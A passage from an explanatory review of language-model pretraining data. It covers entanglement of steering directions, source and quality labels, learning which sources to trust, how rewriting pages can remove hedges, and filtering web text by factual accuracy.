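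The proposed explanation is that a model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so some features have to share directions. The researchers define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature,

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. If the toxicity direction overlaps by 0.8 with a direction for medical vocabulary, each unit of steering away from toxicity also shifts the model by 0.8 along the medical one. At an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is only a quarter as large.

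In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the data grew. The evidence from the Olmo models is less direct. Simple classifiers trained on their activations were about one percentage point better on average at detecting toxicity when the models' training text included 4chan.

### Would the same work for falsehoods?

The researchers leave open whether their result extends beyond toxicity. There are good reasons to doubt that it would hold for popular misconceptions.

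A model can usually recognise toxic text from its wording, but a wrong answer such as "the ball lands after 4 seconds" differs from the correct answer by only one number. A wrong answer also teaches the model something false, which toxic text doesn't necessarily do. Steering the model away from statements it represents as false won't help if it represents the misconception as true. Krestnikov found that small models usually learn a consistent false rule about as readily as the correct one, so more examples of the false rule could strengthen the error.

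The argument is more plausible for false text that appears alongside other false text, such as pages from a conspiracy site. In the theory of Ravfogel and colleagues, described earlier, tracking truth helps a model more when clusters of false statements are more common, so removing all such pages could weaken a useful signal. But a misconception on otherwise reliable pages doesn't provide that signal.

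Researchers originally developed steering to reduce hallucination, so they already have the tools to test this. They could add different amounts of known false text to the pretraining data, then see how easily they can steer each model towards true answers.

### What a source label changes

A label lets the model learn different answers for different sources. Suppose the training text contains 100 answers to the falling-ball question, whose correct answer is 2 seconds.

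| Source | "2 seconds" | "4 seconds" |
|---|---|---|
| Homework forum | 20 | 40 |
| Physics course website | 38 | 2 |

A model that reproduces these frequencies without labels gives "4 seconds" a probability of 42%. If each page begins with its source, the model can learn to give it 67% after the forum's name and 5% after the course's name. In general,

$$p(\text{answer})=\sum_s p(s)\,p(\text{answer}\mid s),$$

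where $s$ is the source. Unlabelled training mainly teaches the left-hand side, and labels make the separate terms on the right easier to learn.

The label doesn't indicate which source is right, and a user who asks the question without naming a source may still get the 42% mixture. A developer therefore has to use the label later, for example by putting the course's name before the user's question.

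Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested source labels on real web text. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain name before its text, and for the last 10% they left it out. The loss covered only the page's text, so the model wasn't trained to predict the domain names. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% over ten tests, compared with 55.7% for one trained without labels. Without labels, the model needed 240 billion tokens to match the labeled model's average.

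The unlabelled last stage is essential. When the researchers labelled every page throughout training and then tested the model without labels, its average score fell to 50.3%.

Labels also raised the score on TruthfulQA, one of the few measures of truthfulness in this literature, from 35.2% to 38.5%. But stricter filtering and more training data each raised it to 37.8%, so most of the gain isn't specific to labels. Each result also comes from a single training run, so some of it may be due to chance.

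After training, the choice of label affected the answers. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% when the name of a trivia site came before the question, 54.7% with no name and 53.6% with 4chan's name. However, replacing each domain name with a random string during training worked just as well on average. The model seems to benefit from learning which pages come from the same site, even when the labels have no meaning of their own.

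### Labels based on a quality score

A source label requires no judgment about the page, but a quality label depends on the accuracy of the classifier that assigns it. If the classifier scores tidy prose highly, it may label a confident wrong answer "good", and the model then learns to produce such answers when prompted for good ones.

Labelling can work well when a classifier can detect the problem. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of the training text, then had the model write after a "good" marker. The model's average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also reduced unwanted text, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method they tried. Labelling during pretraining also worked better than adding the labels only during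 fine-tuning.

These were small models, with 124 million parameters, and the tasks were avoiding toxic language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. The paper lists falsehoods among the problems with web text but doesn't test them. Software can check whether code follows a style guide more easily than it can check most forum answers for accuracy.

Toxicity labels don't always work well. In the 4chan study, two older labelling methods cut the Toxigen score from 41.4 to between 19.0 and 22.0, but lowered the score on a second test only from 31.2 to between 28.3 and 30.1.

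Results on broader quality labels conflict. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that labeling text with its web address sped up training, so that 60 billion tokens worked as well as 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. It found no noticeable difference from adding quality scores or topics. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores and topics do help if they are fine-grained enough.

Labels may also make a model worse at judging text that lacks them. In experiments on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with labels made models worse at inferring from a short passage what kind of text they were reading. A model that relies on the forum's name may get less practice at noticing that an answer sounds unreliable. This could matter when people use the model, because their questions are often short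 and unlabelled.

### Learning which sources to trust

Labels might also affect how much a model learns from a page. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on made-up biographies and measured how many facts they stored. In one experiment, an eighth of the text came from biographies that the model saw 100 times each. The rest was junk about other people, drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared.

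The junk reduced the number of useful facts the model stored by up to a factor of 20. When every useful biography began with the same special token, the reduction was only a factor of two, and it disappeared once the model had seen each useful biography 300 times. The model was given no explanation of the token and had to learn that the facts after it recurred and so were worth storing.

The junk consisted of unrelated facts that didn't contradict the useful biographies. Popular misconceptions are different because they are repeated often. In another version of the experiment, highly repetitive junk didn't harm the model's storage of useful facts, but the researchers didn't test repeated text that contradicts those facts.

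In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each tagged with one of two random strings, along with questions and answers about xyz. Definitions with the first tag always fitted the answers, while those with the second tag were unreliable and never did.

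They then trained the model on new definitions with no questions or answers. The model later relied more on the new definitions that had the reliable tag, so it had learned to rely on one source more than another, even for people it hadn't been asked about. If this happens in pretraining, a model trained on physics textbooks and a forum that contradicts them could also come to rely less on the forum's other claims.

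The effect was small, though, and it weakened when the tags were less consistent. In one test, the model relied even more on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A forum is also sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If its users share their misconceptions with the rest of the web, the other text will make the forum look reliable on those questions.

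### Rewriting can hide the doubt

Developers rewrite pages mainly to get more usable text out of the web. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset for which a 12-billion-parameter model rewrote the lowest-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia. The rewriting shortened the text from about 403 billion tokens to 336 billion. Replacing the original pages with these versions raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average over ten tests from 52.5% to 54.0%, but its MMLU score fell from 48.2% to 47.1%.

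The researchers suggest that rewriting may cause such drops by introducing misinformation. They didn't check whether the rewritten pages were accurate or faithful to the originals, and none of the ten tests was designed to measure truthfulness or calibration.

A faithful rewrite keeps the original's mistakes but can remove the writer's doubt about them. For example, if a forum user wrongly guesses "not sure but i think its 4 secs", a Wikipedia-style version might read "The object reaches the ground in approximately 4 seconds." This example is invented, but the rewritten tea review described earlier lost its "I think" in the same way.

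Rewriting could also hide disagreements. Nemotron-CC's pipeline splits a page into pieces of fewer than 512 tokens, rewrites each one separately and joins the results. In a long thread, the wrong answer and its correction may fall into different pieces. The final page could then state both 4 seconds and 2 seconds as facts, with no sign that one corrects the other. Nobody seems to have counted how often rewriting removes hedges or objections.

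A stronger model with more freedom might correct the answer. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct identify each page's purpose and then write an improved version, filling gaps from its own knowledge. They kept the 10% of rewritten pages that a DCLM-style classifier scored highest. Adding these to filtered web text raised a 7-billion-parameter model's CORE score from 42.0 to 44.5 and its MMLU score from 32.6% to 44.7%. About 82% of the added pages came from originals that the filter would have discarded.

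This freedom allows the model to add errors as well as remove them. The researchers acknowledge the risk and suggest checking the rewritten text for truthfulness in future. The model changed the content most when the original was short or contained little information, as many forum replies do. But they report that the added pages improved the trained model's truthfulness and knowledge, so any new errors didn't outweigh the benefits on their tests. Their method also takes more compute than simple rephrasing because it needs a larger model.

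Later methods emphasize faithfulness more. *RePro* (2025) trains its rewriting model with reinforcement learning to preserve a page's meaning, and reports that the rewrites also keep the page's style and genre. This should preserve more hedges, but the model also clarifies "unclear information or logical gaps", which could include a writer's uncertainty.

*DataOrchestra* (2026) uses a language model to check whether rewritten text kept the original content and "introduced no factually incorrect or hallucinated information". A rewrite that keeps the wrong answer of 4 seconds passes both checks, because the error was already in the original. A rewrite that corrects the answer to 2 seconds could fail the first check.

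Nvidia has since concentrated on better pages, which leaves less poor writing for a model to repair. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company rewrote pages from the second-highest of its five quality levels to produce 2.1 trillion new tokens, and trained only on web text of medium quality or above.

### Filtering by factual accuracy

A few developers have started to select pretraining text using measures closer to accuracy. Garrod and colleagues trained a small model on GPT-4.1-mini's judgments to score accuracy, then applied it to 322 million educational web pages. They kept only pages that scored at or above the median on accuracy and on two measures of teaching style. Because the filter combines all three scores, it can't show the effect of selecting for accuracy alone.

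It may also miss isolated errors, because the pipeline scores each page in chunks of 512 tokens and averages the results. If a wrong answer lowers the score of one chunk by two points on an eight-chunk page, the page's score falls by only a quarter of a point.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a filter for "factual documents", which seems to mean pages with useful facts rather than pages that someone has checked. The model's developers looked at the top five search results that contained useful facts and found that their pipeline had discarded 24% of them and kept 35%. The other 41% had never been in the corpus. An 8-billion-parameter classifier found valuable pages that a smaller one had rejected, but running it on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so the developers first applied filters that needed less compute.

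An accuracy score might be more useful as a label than as a cutoff. If a page's score is wrongly low, a cutoff removes the page, while a label keeps it in the training data, where the model can still learn from it and can also learn how reliable the score is. The judge's misconceptions would still make some labels wrong, and no one seems to have published an experiment that tests this approach.
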